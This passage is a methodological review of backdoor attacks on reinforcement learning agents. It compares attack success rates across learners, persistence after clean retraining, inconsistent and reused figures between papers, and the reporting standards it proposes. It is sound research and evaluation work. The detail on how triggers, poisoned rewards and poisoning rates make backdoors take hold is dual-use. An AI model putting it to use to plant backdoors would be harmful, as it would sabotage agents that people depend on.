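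*Fox in the Henhouse* contains one of the few published series of this kind. The victim, a PPO agent with memory, played Surround, a two-player Atari game. The trigger was an opponent that did nothing for four steps, and the backdoor made the victim do nothing for the next four. The researchers then trained the victim further against normal opponents. The last column gives the victim's score when the opponent spent 30% of its time performing the trigger.

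| Clean steps | ASR | Score without trigger | Score with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.2% | 9.0 | 0.7 |
| 64,000 | 78.5% | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| 76,800 | 73.1% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| 89,600 | 72.3% | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| 102,400 | 69.7% | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| 115,200 | 71.7% | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| 128,000 | 69.5% | 9.4 | 3.1 |

Persistence after 128,000 steps is 84%. Correcting for the base rate makes almost no difference, because the victim produced the backdoor's actions only 0.7% of the time against normal opponents. Halving the ASR would mean a fall to about 42%. That would take about 390,000 steps in total if the ASR kept falling at its average pace, or about 490,000 if it fell by a constant proportion. But the last four values are within 3 points of each other, so the decline may have stopped. The series is too short to tell which of these is right.

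Ma and colleagues tracked PPO agents for longer on two control tasks, Acrobot and Pendulum, over one million and five million clean steps. The ASR fell gradually but never reached zero, and performance without the trigger hardly changed. They also tried varying the learning rate during retraining, which works well on image classifiers. They report that the ASR then began to fall sooner but fell less overall. Varying the learning rate would therefore look better than ordinary retraining in a short test but worse in a long one.

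The varied learning rate also sharply reduced the agents' performance on the original task, and it did not recover. An ASR curve therefore needs a clean-return curve beside it, because an agent that has forgotten how to play may also stop taking the target action. The ASR curve should preferably show the average probability of the target action, because the share of actions that match the target can stay at 100% while that probability falls and the backdoor comes closer to failing.

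## Results under DQN, A2C and PPO

A backdoor might be easier to implant with one algorithm than another, because DQN, A2C and PPO store data, explore and update the network differently. Most of the evidence comes from separate papers, which rarely use the same tasks, rewards and triggers.

| Attack | Learners | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | A2C type | Atari |
| BadRL | Probably A2C type | Atari |
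| SleeperNets | PPO | Atari and four others |
| Q-Incept | Mainly PPO | Atari and three others |
| TrojanentRL | A2C type | Atari |
| InfrectroRL | PPO | Atari |
| UNIDOOR | PPO | Simple control, PyBullet robots |
| UNIDOOR | DDPG, MADDPG | Multi-agent games |
| TooBadRL | PPO, TRPO, A2C | Simple control, PyBullet robots |
| Daze | PPO, DQN | Atari |
| Daze | PPO, TD3 | MuJoCo |

The closest comparison between papers is TrojDRL on Breakout and Q\*bert. Its success rate was above 98% both in the original tests, which used an A2C-type learner, and in the SleeperNets paper, where Rathbun and colleagues ran its weak version against PPO. The rates barely differed between the two learners, but the trigger and the size of the poisoned rewards also changed, and rates this close to 100% leave little room for a difference to appear.

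### Daze under DQN and TD3

Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze, their attack through a corrupted simulator, on three learning algorithms. For the Atari and MuJoCo tasks, they used the default settings of CleanRL, a public collection of reinforcement learning code, and changed only the task and the length of training. Each result is a mean over five seeds, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

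| Task and learner | Poisoning rate | ASR | Clean return | Unpoisoned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert, PPO | 0.3% | 99.3% ± 0.2 | 18,052 ± 883 | 17,322 ± 1,773 |
| Q\*bert, DQN | 0.3% | 96.5% ± 2.3 | 13,529 ± 1,498 | 13,574 ± 910 |
| Q\*bert, DQN | 1% | 95.0% ± 3.0 | 12,805 ± 3,365 | 13,574 ± 910 |
| Breakout, PPO | 0.3% | 97.6% ± 0.1 | 466 ± 31 | 477 ± 9 |
| Breakout, DQN | 0.3% | 74.1% ± 17.1 | 334 ± 90 | 349 ± 48 |
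| Breakout, DQN | 1% | 90.1% ± 6.6 | 321 ± 61 | 349 ± 48 |
| Half Cheetah, TD3 | 1% | 99.5% ± 0.1 | 14,660 ± 870 | 14,352 ± 1,057 |
| Hopper, TD3 | 1% | 99.9% ± 0.1 | 3,292 ± 100 | 2,085 ± 287 |
| Reacher, TD3 | 1% | 100% ± 0.0 | −4.8 ± 0.1 | −4.8 ± 0.1 |

On Breakout with a 0.3% poisoning rate, the attack's success rate was 23.5 percentage points lower under DQN than under PPO, a gap of about three standard errors. The DQN runs also varied widely, so some agents probably learned the backdoor much better than others. Raising the poisoning rate to 1% brought the mean success rate to 90.1%, though with five seeds that rise is just under two standard errors. Rathbun and colleagues call the DQN results preliminary and describe the success rates as above 90%, but the success rate on Breakout at 0.3% poisoning was below that.

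TD3 did better than PPO, which reached 92.4% to 98.5% on the same three tasks. But the victim agents differed greatly in skill. An unpoisoned Half Cheetah agent earned 14,352 points under TD3 and 1,736 under PPO, so the two must have moved very differently and visited different states.

The PPO and TD3 tables both list the unpoisoned Hopper return as 2,085.4 ± 287.0. Two separate sets of five runs would almost never match this exactly, and the baselines for the other two tasks differ between the learners. The figure most likely comes from the PPO runs, since Rathbun and colleagues also use it to judge their other PPO runs on Hopper. If it were also the correct TD3 baseline, the poisoned TD3 agents would have a clean-return ratio of 158%. The data therefore support the claim that Daze did not reduce TD3 agents' return on Half Cheetah and Reacher, but they do not support that claim for Hopper.

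Rathbun and colleagues suspect that TD3 does better because it bootstraps, meaning that it estimates an action's value partly from the estimated value of the next state. Once the network has learned that a period of random actions has low value, any action that leads to one immediately gets a low estimate too. They argue that PPO relies more on the rewards that actually follow, which vary more between episodes. They didn't test this explanation, and the DQN results count against it. DQN also bootstraps and replays old data, as TD3 does, but its success rates were lower than PPO's on both games.

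### Greedy and sampled actions can give the same success rate

On Atari, the Daze tests measured ASR as the average probability of the target action. For a DQN agent without random exploration, this probability can only be 0 or 1 in any one state:

$$\pi^+(a^+ \mid \delta(s)) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a^+ = \arg\max_a Q(\delta(s), a) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A PPO agent samples its actions, so its probability of taking the target action in a given state can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose a DQN agent and a PPO agent both have an ASR of 75%. The DQN agent always takes the target action in three quarters of the states and never in the rest, while the PPO agent might take it 75% of the time in every state. An attacker who needs the target action five frames in a row would get it from this PPO agent only $0.75^5$, or 24%, of the time. The DQN agent could come close to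 75% if it tends to respond the same way in neighbouring frames.

This difference can't explain DQN's lower rates under Daze, however. If the PPO agent always took its most probable action, it could fail only in states where the target action has a probability of 50% or less. Each of those states lowers the average by at least half as much as a complete failure would, which gives

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{greedy}} \ge 1 - 2\,(1 - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{sampled}})$$

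PPO's rate is at least 95.2% on Breakout and 98.6% on Q\*bert, still above DQN's rates. Random exploration during the DQN tests could explain the small gap on Q\*bert, but not the one on Breakout, where a perfect backdoor would score about 96% even with 5% random actions.

Sampling may matter more in the comparison with TD3, which outputs one fixed action, while PPO samples its action from a bell curve. If both had learned to respond to the trigger with −0.9 at each of Half Cheetah's six joints, which is within 0.2 of the target, TD3 would have an ASR of 100%. PPO, sampling around −0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each joint, would have an ASR of 35%. If Rathbun and colleagues scored PPO's sampled actions, some of TD3's lead may come from this sampling. Scoring PPO's mean actions as well would show how much.

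### A2C against PPO in TooBadRL

*TooBadRL* compares six attacks on nine tasks, using algorithms that include A2C and TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a forerunner of PPO that sets a firm limit on how far each update can move the policy. Six of the tasks are simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and the other three use PyBullet robots. The comparison does not include Atari games or DQN.

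The table below shows the published results for four of the attacks, averaged over the nine tasks. It gives the ASR, with clean performance in brackets, on a scale where 0% is the worst return observed on a task and 100% is the best.

| Attack | PPO | TRPO | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| TooBadRL | 94.0% (90.4%) | 78.5% (90.8%) | 62.6% (69.2%) |
| UNIDOOR | 84.0% (90.9%) | 66.5% (89.1%) | 56.7% (69.4%) |
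| BadRL | 80.3% (93.7%) | 62.8% (90.5%) | 48.7% (70.8%) |
| TrojDRL | 77.0% (80.7%) | 60.2% (77.6%) | 45.2% (57.4%) |

Across the six attacks, PPO has the highest ASR in all 54 combinations of attack and task, and A2C has the lowest in 53. The A2C agents were also worse at the tasks, so their low ASR may not mean that A2C is harder to backdoor. The results table doesn't include unpoisoned scores, which would show how well each learner normally does.

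Results for one of the attacks, PAIT, suggest that poisoning wasn't the main reason for A2C's poor play. On a walking task, PAIT's ASR was 0.03% or less under every learner, so it implanted practically no backdoor. Clean performance was nevertheless only 83% under A2C, compared with 100% under PPO. The A2C agents had probably learned to walk less well, and a learner that struggles with the task may also struggle to learn the backdoor.

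The table also contains impossible entries. Its combined score is the harmonic mean of ASR and clean performance, which can't exceed twice the smaller of the two. For TrojDRL on a lunar landing task under A2C, the ASR is 3.8%, so the combined score can't be above 7.6%, but the table gives 20.9%. It also lists an average ASR of 82.9% for the paper's own attack on Half Cheetah, but the figures for the three learners average 73.2%. That is below TrojDRL's 75.2%, so the claim that the paper's attack had the highest average on Half Cheetah is wrong.

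Such errors don't overturn a pattern this regular, but they make its size uncertain. A2C also can't be resistant in general, because Kiourti and colleagues measured 99% to 100% on Atari with a learner of the same type.

### Other pairs of learners give no stable ranking

In the physical robot trials from *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, three of the four attacks succeeded less often under TRPO than under PPO. BadRL's success rate fell by 10.5 points to 46.5%, SleeperNets' by 9.4 points to 11.9%, and that of the paper's own attack by 7.2 points to 76.3%. TrojDRL's success rate was 43.9% under TRPO, 9.4 points higher than under PPO.

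If each figure came from 100 trials, the standard error of these differences would be 5 to 7 points, so none of them would be conclusive on its own.

Ma and colleagues tested UNIDOOR with PPO on one group of tasks and with two other algorithms on multi-agent games, so PPO's effect cannot be separated from that of the tasks. The two algorithms used on the games can be compared with each other. They are DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), from which TD3 was developed, and its multi-agent version, MADDPG, which trains the agents with shared information.

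| Game and number of backdoors | UNIDOOR's ASR, DDPG | UNIDOOR's ASR, MADDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, one | 78.2% | 62.3% |
| WorldCom, one | 97.6% | 65.4% |
| Predator-prey, several | 49.0% | 18.8% |
| WorldCom, several | 4.9% | 50.0% |

DDPG was easier to attack in three of the four cases, but much harder in the fourth. With a single backdoor, all four rival attacks did better under MADDPG in both games, although most of their rates were below 20%. These results, from only three seeds, suggest that the learner's effect depends on the attack as well as the task.

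*PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists results under several learners, but these results don't compare victims. The paper studies safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent must earn reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. In this paper the limit is 25, and the cost rises when the agent enters a hazard. PPO trains a reckless teacher that ignores the cost, and one of three other learners (PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian or RCPO) trains a careful teacher by penalising the cost. The backdoored agent then learns to copy the reckless teacher when the trigger is present and the careful one otherwise.

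The table shows results for the PointGoal task, with the trigger present in about one in ten training episodes. Each cell gives the average without the trigger, then the average with it.

| Careful teacher | Agent's reward | Agent's cost | Teacher's own cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 8.3, 8.8 | 12.9, 30.0 | 17.7, 14.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.8, 23.2 | 24.9, 48.1 | 28.2, 31.4 |
| RCPO | 15.9, 21.7 | 22.6, 45.9 | 26.2, 26.3 |

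The trigger, a particular arrangement of five vases, roughly doubled the cost without lowering the reward, so checking for a drop in reward would have missed the attack. It hardly changed the cost of the unpoisoned teachers, shown in the last column as a control, so the backdoor must account for most of the increase. The differences between rows mainly reflect the teachers, so they are weak evidence of which learner is easiest to poison.

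### Possible causes, still untested

None of these studies changed one part of a learner at a time, so the explanations for their differences are conjecture.

Limited exploration is a plausible reason for DQN's uneven results on Breakout. If a DQN agent acts randomly 1% of the time, it randomly picks any given one of the four actions in 0.25% of triggered states. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, a run of 15 million steps has 45,000 triggered states, so the agent randomly tries that action about 110 times. A PPO agent, by contrast, keeps sampling any action that still has a reasonable probability under its policy.

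Early in training, DQN agents explore much more, but an agent that plays almost at random loses little when Daze replaces its actions with random ones. The penalty may still be mild later in training, because it lasts only eight steps and about 20 states pass between hits in Breakout. The target action would then be only slightly better than the others, and a small error in DQN's estimates could lead it to choose a different action.

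Replay lets DQN reuse a rare poisoned step many times, but the poisoned reward may become outdated while it is stored. SleeperNets, for example, subtracts the estimated future value from the reward when it poisons a step. If the true future value rises from 20 to 30 while the step is in memory, the correction is too small by 9.9 points at $\gamma = 0.99$. With a poisoned reward of 1 for the target action, this error could easily outweigh the intended difference between actions. PPO discards its data before the values can change much.

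PPO's limit on each update should slow the backdoor only slightly. The limit removes the incentive to raise an action's probability further once a batch has raised it by 20%. If every batch with a trigger raised the target action's probability by that much, about 25 of them would take it from 1% to 95%. A run of 15 million steps has nearly 15,000 batches of 1,024 steps.

Many versions of PPO also rescale the advantages in each small batch to a standard deviation of 1. If a batch of 256 advantages already has that standard deviation and an attacker changes one of them to 40, rescaling shrinks the poisoned advantage to about 15 and the clean ones to 37% of their size. This weakens the training signal for both the backdoor and the original task. An A2C learner without rescaling would use the full 40.

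Reward clipping can't explain the Daze results by shrinking poisoned rewards, because Daze doesn't change rewards.

### Testing the claim that an attack works on any learner

Rathbun and colleagues conclude from their DQN and TD3 results that Daze remains effective when the attacker doesn't know the training algorithm. Ma and colleagues call UNIDOOR algorithm-agnostic. *TooBadRL* describes its attack as consistent across learners, although its average success rate is 94% under PPO and 63% under A2C. *Fox in the Henhouse* bases a similar claim on theory, arguing that DQN and PPO both rely on estimates of action values, so making the backdoor action more valuable should influence both.

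That argument explains why an attacker may not need to know which learning algorithm the agent uses, but algorithms may still differ in how well they learn the backdoor from the same amount of poisoning.

A direct comparison of DQN, A2C and PPO would use Atari games, which all three can play. Researchers would keep the attack, trigger, target action, network and number of training steps the same, and would also train unpoisoned agents with each algorithm. They would then test every agent on the same recorded frames with the trigger inserted, because agents with different skills reach different states when they play. For each agent, they would report the average probability of the target action and how often it is the agent's first choice.

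The test would need several poisoning rates, because the learners may have different thresholds. If other DQN runs vary as much as those on Breakout, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 12 seeds per setting, or 432 poisoned runs across three learners, four games and three poisoning rates. Further runs could change one component at a time, for example by giving DQN a smaller memory, removing PPO's limit on updates or rescaling A2C's advantages.

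Each learner would still gather its own training data. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the agent learns from a fixed dataset. *CS-GBA* (2026) presents a backdoor attack on three offline learners. Researchers could give every offline learner the same poisoned records, but this test would leave out exploration, which may be one of the main reasons DQN and PPO respond differently.

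## Why one attack scores 27% in one paper and 99% in another

Researchers often test a new attack against TrojDRL, so several papers list its success rate on the Atari games Breakout and Q\*bert. Kiourti and colleagues reported that agents attacked with TrojDRL took the target action in 99% to 100% of triggered states on both games. Vyas and colleagues listed 26.9% and 32.9%. Reward limits and reused results can account for some of the gaps between papers, but the published details aren't enough to determine why the figures from Vyas and colleagues are so low.

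### Five papers side by side

Where a cell has two entries, the first is for Breakout and the second for Q\*bert.

| | Kiourti and colleagues | Rathbun and colleagues (2024) | Rathbun and colleagues (2025) | Vyas and colleagues | Rathbun and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL's ASR | 99–100%; 99–100% | 99.8%; 98.4% | 99.3%; 22.5% | 26.9%; 32.9% | 98.5%; 88.2% |
| Learner | A2C type | PPO | PPO | Not stated | PPO |
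| Poisoning rate | 0.025% | At most 0.03% | 0.1%; 0.3% | Not stated | 0.3% |
| Trigger | 3×3 grey square | 6×6 checkerboard | 6×6 checkerboard | Not stated | 6×6 checkerboard |
| Target action | Not stated | Right; right | Do nothing; right | Not stated | Do nothing; right |
| Poisoned rewards | 1 and −1 | 5 and −5 | Limited to the normal range | Not stated | 5 and −5 |
| Attacker may change actions | Strong attacker only | No | Yes (implied) | Not stated | Yes |
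| ASR | Share of triggered states | Mean probability, on states from clean play | Mean probability | Share of actions in triggered episodes | Mean probability |

On Q\*bert, the attack's score fell from 98.4% in 2024 to 22.5% in 2025, probably because the attacker could no longer write rewards outside the normal range. That is the main documented change. The learner, trigger and target action were the same, and the 2025 agents saw 45,000 poisoned steps (0.3% of 15 million), more than twice the 20,000 in the original attack. On Breakout, the reward limit made little difference (99.8% and 99.3%), but the target action had also changed from "move right" to "do nothing", so the two scores don't measure the same behaviour.

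In their 2019 preprint, Kiourti and colleagues put the trigger patch only on the last of the stacked frames, which changes 9 input values. Rathbun and colleagues put a larger patch on all four frames, which changes 144. The larger trigger may be easier for a network to learn, but none of the five papers tested this for TrojDRL.

### The unexplained 27%

Vyas and colleagues don't give the learner, poisoning rate or training length they used for TrojDRL, though they do for TrojanentRL, their own attack through a corrupted software component. They say their evaluation followed the method of Cui and colleagues, who had cut TrojDRL's poisoning rate to roughly a tenth of the original and measured 26.8% on Breakout and 35.3% on Q\*bert. Vyas and colleagues report similar results, 26.9% and 32.9%, so a low poisoning rate looks like the obvious cause of the low scores.

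The results for TrojanentRL count against a low poisoning rate as the explanation. Vyas and colleagues compare TrojanentRL to TrojDRL's weak attack, and it poisoned 0.025% of 80 million steps, just as the original TrojDRL did. Its ASR was still only 29.9% on Breakout and 31.3% on Q\*bert. Something else must have kept TrojanentRL's ASR low, and it may have kept TrojDRL's low too.

The way of testing is another candidate. Vyas and colleagues counted actions during episodes with the trigger, while the SleeperNets test added the trigger to states from clean play. Suppose an agent takes the target action in 99% of triggered states that resemble normal play, but in only 20% of the odd positions it reaches after misbehaving. If 100 of the 1,000 states in a triggered episode resemble normal play, its ASR in that episode is

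$$\frac{100 \times 0.99 + 900 \times 0.20}{1{,}000} = 27.9\%$$

In this invented example, the same agent would score 99% on states from clean play. The effect can't be universal, because Vyas and colleagues used the same test and measured between 98.9% and 100% for TrojDRL on Pong, Seaquest and Beam Rider. Running both tests on the same agents would show how much the effect matters on Breakout.

Even two tests with a permanent trigger can differ in how they treat a lost life. When measuring scores under the trigger, Kiourti and colleagues left about two states clean at the start and after each lost life so that the agent could restart the game. In Breakout, the player must press "fire" to launch the next ball. Without the clean states, an agent whose target action is "do nothing" could wait indefinitely, and every waiting frame would count as a success. If it took the target action in 100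 of 200 frames of play and then in 1,800 frames of waiting, its ASR would be 95% instead of 50%.

The preprint's definition of attack success also included a comparison with how often a normal agent takes the target action, but the conference version left this out. The comparison would help show whether an ASR of 26.9% on Breakout reflects a backdoor, since an agent choosing at random among the game's four actions would take the target action 25% of the time.

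### Two successes and one failure

For the restricted TrojDRL on Car Racing, Rathbun and colleagues report a mean ASR of 73.0% and a standard deviation of 46.7 points over three seeds. No success rate can exceed 100%, and this pins down the three results almost completely. If two runs reached 100% and one reached 19%, the mean is 73% and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{27^2 + 27^2 + 54^2}{2}} \approx 46.8$$

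This is the largest standard deviation that three success rates with a mean of 73% can have. Each run's success rate must have been within half a point of those values for the results to round to the published figures.

So no agent had an ASR near 73%. The backdoor worked fully in two runs and apparently not at all in the third, whose 19% is close to the 18.1% that the same attack averaged with a smaller poisoned reward. An attacker would want to know how often a training run succeeds, and three runs are too few to estimate that well. With two successes in three, a standard 95% interval for the chance of success per run is 9% to 99%. The usual interval for a mean, −43% to 189%, is even less useful here because it assumes that results scatter around a middle value.

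The restricted BadRL's 44.1% ± 47.0 on the same task fits one run at about 98% and two at 17%. TrojDRL's 29-point lead in the table may therefore come from two successful runs out of three against one out of three. If both attacks were equally reliable and three of the six runs succeeded, TrojDRL would have at least two of those successes half the time.

Averages also don't show whether any single run combined a high ASR with a high clean return. The same TrojDRL agents kept a mean of only 26.6% of the normal clean return. The two agents with working backdoors may have been unable to drive while the third could, or one agent may have had a working backdoor and also driven well. Listing the ASR and clean return for each of the three runs would show which.

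*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) showed on an Atari benchmark that comparing averages can lead to different conclusions from a fuller statistical analysis. It recommends confidence intervals computed by resampling the runs, plots of how scores are distributed, and the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. The interquartile mean suits ordinary game scores, but it is a poor choice for a backdoor that either takes hold or doesn't. The share of successful runs is more informative in that case, because the interquartile mean can discard the failures.

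### Sticky actions

Game settings can also change the results. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) recommended "sticky actions", where the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This makes it harder for an agent to succeed by memorising a fixed sequence of moves. In all three papers, Rathbun and colleagues used versions of Breakout and Q\*bert with sticky actions switched off.

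Switching on sticky actions would not directly affect an ASR based on the policy's probabilities. But if researchers counted the action the emulator carried out in the first frame after a brief trigger appeared, even a perfect backdoor would have an ASR of only about 75%, unless the agent had already been taking the target action. Game scores under the trigger and time to failure could also change, since the agent would have less exact control.

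### Picking the best setting afterwards

The SleeperNets comparison reported the best of six settings for its own attack and the best of two for each rival on most tasks. This difference in selection can create an apparent lead. If all settings were equally good and each three-seed average had a random error of 15 points, the best of two averages would exceed the true value by about 8 points on average, and the best of six by about 19. The attack with six settings would appear to lead by more than 10 points without being any better.

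This assumed error is realistic for clean return on Safety Car, where most standard deviations were between 25 and 51 points. The remedy is to choose a setting with one group of seeds and report results from new seeds.

Testing a rival attack in a restricted form can mislead later readers who forget the restriction. Rathbun and colleagues left BadRL out of their 2025 experiments, partly because it had often done worse than TrojDRL in their earlier tests. Those tests used BadRL without its tuned trigger. With that trigger, Cui and colleagues had measured 100% on both Breakout and Q\*bert. Rathbun and colleagues explain that an attacker could add trigger tuning to any attack, but their decision meant that the full BadRL was never compared with Q-Incept.

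Adapting a competing attack to a new kind of task raises the same difficulty, as the conflicting results for TrojDRL with continuous actions show. Researchers should first reproduce one of the attack's published results, so that readers can tell whether the attack or the adaptation is weak.

### Figures that reappear under other settings

The 2026 paper on Daze compares Daze with Q-Incept at a stated poisoning rate of 0.3%. The clean returns it lists for Q-Incept are identical to those Rathbun and colleagues published in 2025 for lower poisoning rates.

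| Game | 2026 paper, stated rate 0.3% | 2025 paper, lower rate | 2025 paper, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 17,749 ± 1,380 | 17,749 ± 1,380 (0.1%) | 18,381 ± 882 (0.3%) |
| Frogger | 437.9 ± 10.4 | 437.9 ± 10.4 (0.1%) | 392.3 ± 37.4 (0.3%) |
| Pacman | 457.1 ± 87.3 | 457.1 ± 87.3 (0.1%) | 583.0 ± 116.2 (0.3%) |
| Breakout | 456.1 ± 19.7 | 456.1 ± 19.7 (0.05%) | 460.8 ± 20.3 (0.1%) |

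The 2026 table almost certainly reuses the earlier results, because new runs would practically never reproduce four means and four standard deviations exactly. However, its figures don't all come from the same rows. For Pacman, it lists the 2025 clean return at 0.1% beside an ASR of 100%, which matches the 2025 result at 0.3%. The 2025 ASR at 0.1% was 60.1%. Copying from the wrong row would produce this pattern.

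Rathbun and colleagues write that Daze greatly outperforms the earlier attacks in clean return, but the comparison depends on which row is used. Against Q-Incept's 2025 results at 0.3%, Daze's lead shrinks from 135 points to 9 on Pacman and grows from 42 to 88 on Frogger, while on Q\*bert a lead of 303 points becomes a deficit of 329. The choice of row doesn't affect the paper's main finding, that Daze can implant a backdoor without access to rewards.

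The 2026 paper's TrojDRL figures may come from the SleeperNets paper. Its ASRs of 98.5% ± 2.0 on Breakout and 88.2% ± 6.3 on Q\*bert match the SleeperNets results for the smaller poisoned reward to the last digit. The SleeperNets runs used rewards of 1 and −1, a poisoning budget of 0.03%, no changed actions and three seeds, while the 2026 paper reports rewards of 5 and −5, a poisoning rate of 0.3%, changed actions and five seeds. If the figures are reused, the settings in the last column of the five-paper table did not produce the results listed there. The 10-point gap on Q\*bert between the 2024 and 2026 columns would then come from the size of the poisoned reward within one set of experiments, and the table's five columns would cover only four independent studies.

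One baseline has the same problem, with less effect. The 2026 paper lists 13,574 ± 910 as the return of unpoisoned DQN agents on Q\*bert, but the 2025 paper reports that figure for agents with 1% of their data poisoned. Its unpoisoned agents earned 13,724 ± 974. Using that return as the baseline would lower Daze's clean-return ratio at 0.3% from 99.7% to 98.6%.

Reusing results saves computing time and can make comparisons more consistent, provided the researchers say where each number came from and the settings match. The 2026 paper doesn't mention any reuse in its notes on attack settings or on the fairness of its comparisons.

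### When 3% can be less than 0.025%

A lower poisoning rate suggests a better attack only if both attackers have the same access. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes SCAB (supply-chain backdoor), in which the attacker supplies another agent for the victim to train with. SCAB poisons about 3% of the training data, 120 times TrojDRL's original 0.025%. But its attacker has no access to the victim's rewards or network parameters and acts only through the supplied agent's moves, which are legal in the game.

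One attack is clearly less demanding than another only if it needs no more poisoning and no more access. Neither SCAB nor TrojDRL is clearly less demanding than the other, because no formula converts access to rewards into a percentage of poisoned steps. Rathbun and colleagues point out that TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept would all fail if the attacker could neither read nor change rewards. Raising their poisoning rates to 3% would not help.

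Even attacks with the same stated rate can alter different amounts of training, as Daze and competing attacks did on MuJoCo. On Atari, Daze's random actions raised its share of altered steps from 0.3% to between 0.42% and 0.53%, depending on the game.

### A different order on a real robot

In the SleeperNets paper, SleeperNets had the highest ASR on all six simulated tasks, followed by restricted TrojDRL and then restricted BadRL. The TurtleBot3 trials in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* reversed this order, with BadRL first and SleeperNets last. DGBA, the attack proposed in that paper, beat all three.

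These trials don't establish that BadRL is the better attack in general. They counted whole manoeuvres, and a camera on a moving robot sees a printed patch from changing angles and distances. The robot's control software may also smooth out an abrupt command before it reaches the wheels. An attack that produces the target action in every simulated frame can therefore fail to produce a visible turn. The reversal means that a ranking from Atari can't replace a test on the robot.

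### Shared test suites

Kiourti and colleagues published their code, and Rathbun and colleagues built their experiments on a public collection of learning algorithms. But the field lacks a common test that fixes the remaining choices.

Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoors in DRL*, trained both clean and backdoored agents in four environments: LavaWorld, a randomised version of it, Colorful Memory and a modified Safety Gymnasium. Their triggers are situations that can occur in ordinary play, so a clean agent's reaction to them is easier to interpret than its reaction to a strange patch of pixels.

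TrojAI, a US government research programme, has used reinforcement learning agents in some rounds of its public competition, where defenders receive trained networks and must identify which ones have backdoors. Vyas and colleagues refer to TrojAI's benchmarks when they call one proposed defence impractical because of its training overhead. Such a competition ranks detectors, because the organisers choose the attacks.

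The same environments could also be used to rank attacks. The organisers would need to set the same learner, target actions and training length for every attack, and supply unpoisoned agents and a set of recorded test states. They would need a separate ranking for each level of access, so that an attacker who controls only a simulator isn't ranked against one who can rewrite the victim's memory.

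### The minimum a paper should report

Most of the confusion over TrojDRL's success rate would disappear if each paper gave the following for every attack it tests, including rivals:

- The ASR and clean return of each training run, listed together, with the number of runs.
- Raw scores with and without the trigger, for both backdoored and unpoisoned agents.
- The target action, and how often an unpoisoned agent takes it in the same triggered states.
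- The source of the test states, and whether the ASR counts actions or averages probabilities. For continuous actions, the tolerance as well.
- The trigger's size, position and duration, and which stacked frames contain it.
- The number of triggered steps, other altered steps and total training steps.
- The smallest and largest poisoned rewards, beside the environment's normal range.
- Everything the attacker can read or change, including the victim's network.
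- The learner, its settings and the exact version of the environment, including sticky actions and the handling of lost lives.
- Every setting the researchers tried, how they chose the one they report, and whether the final results come from new seeds.
- The origin of every reused figure, with the settings that produced it.
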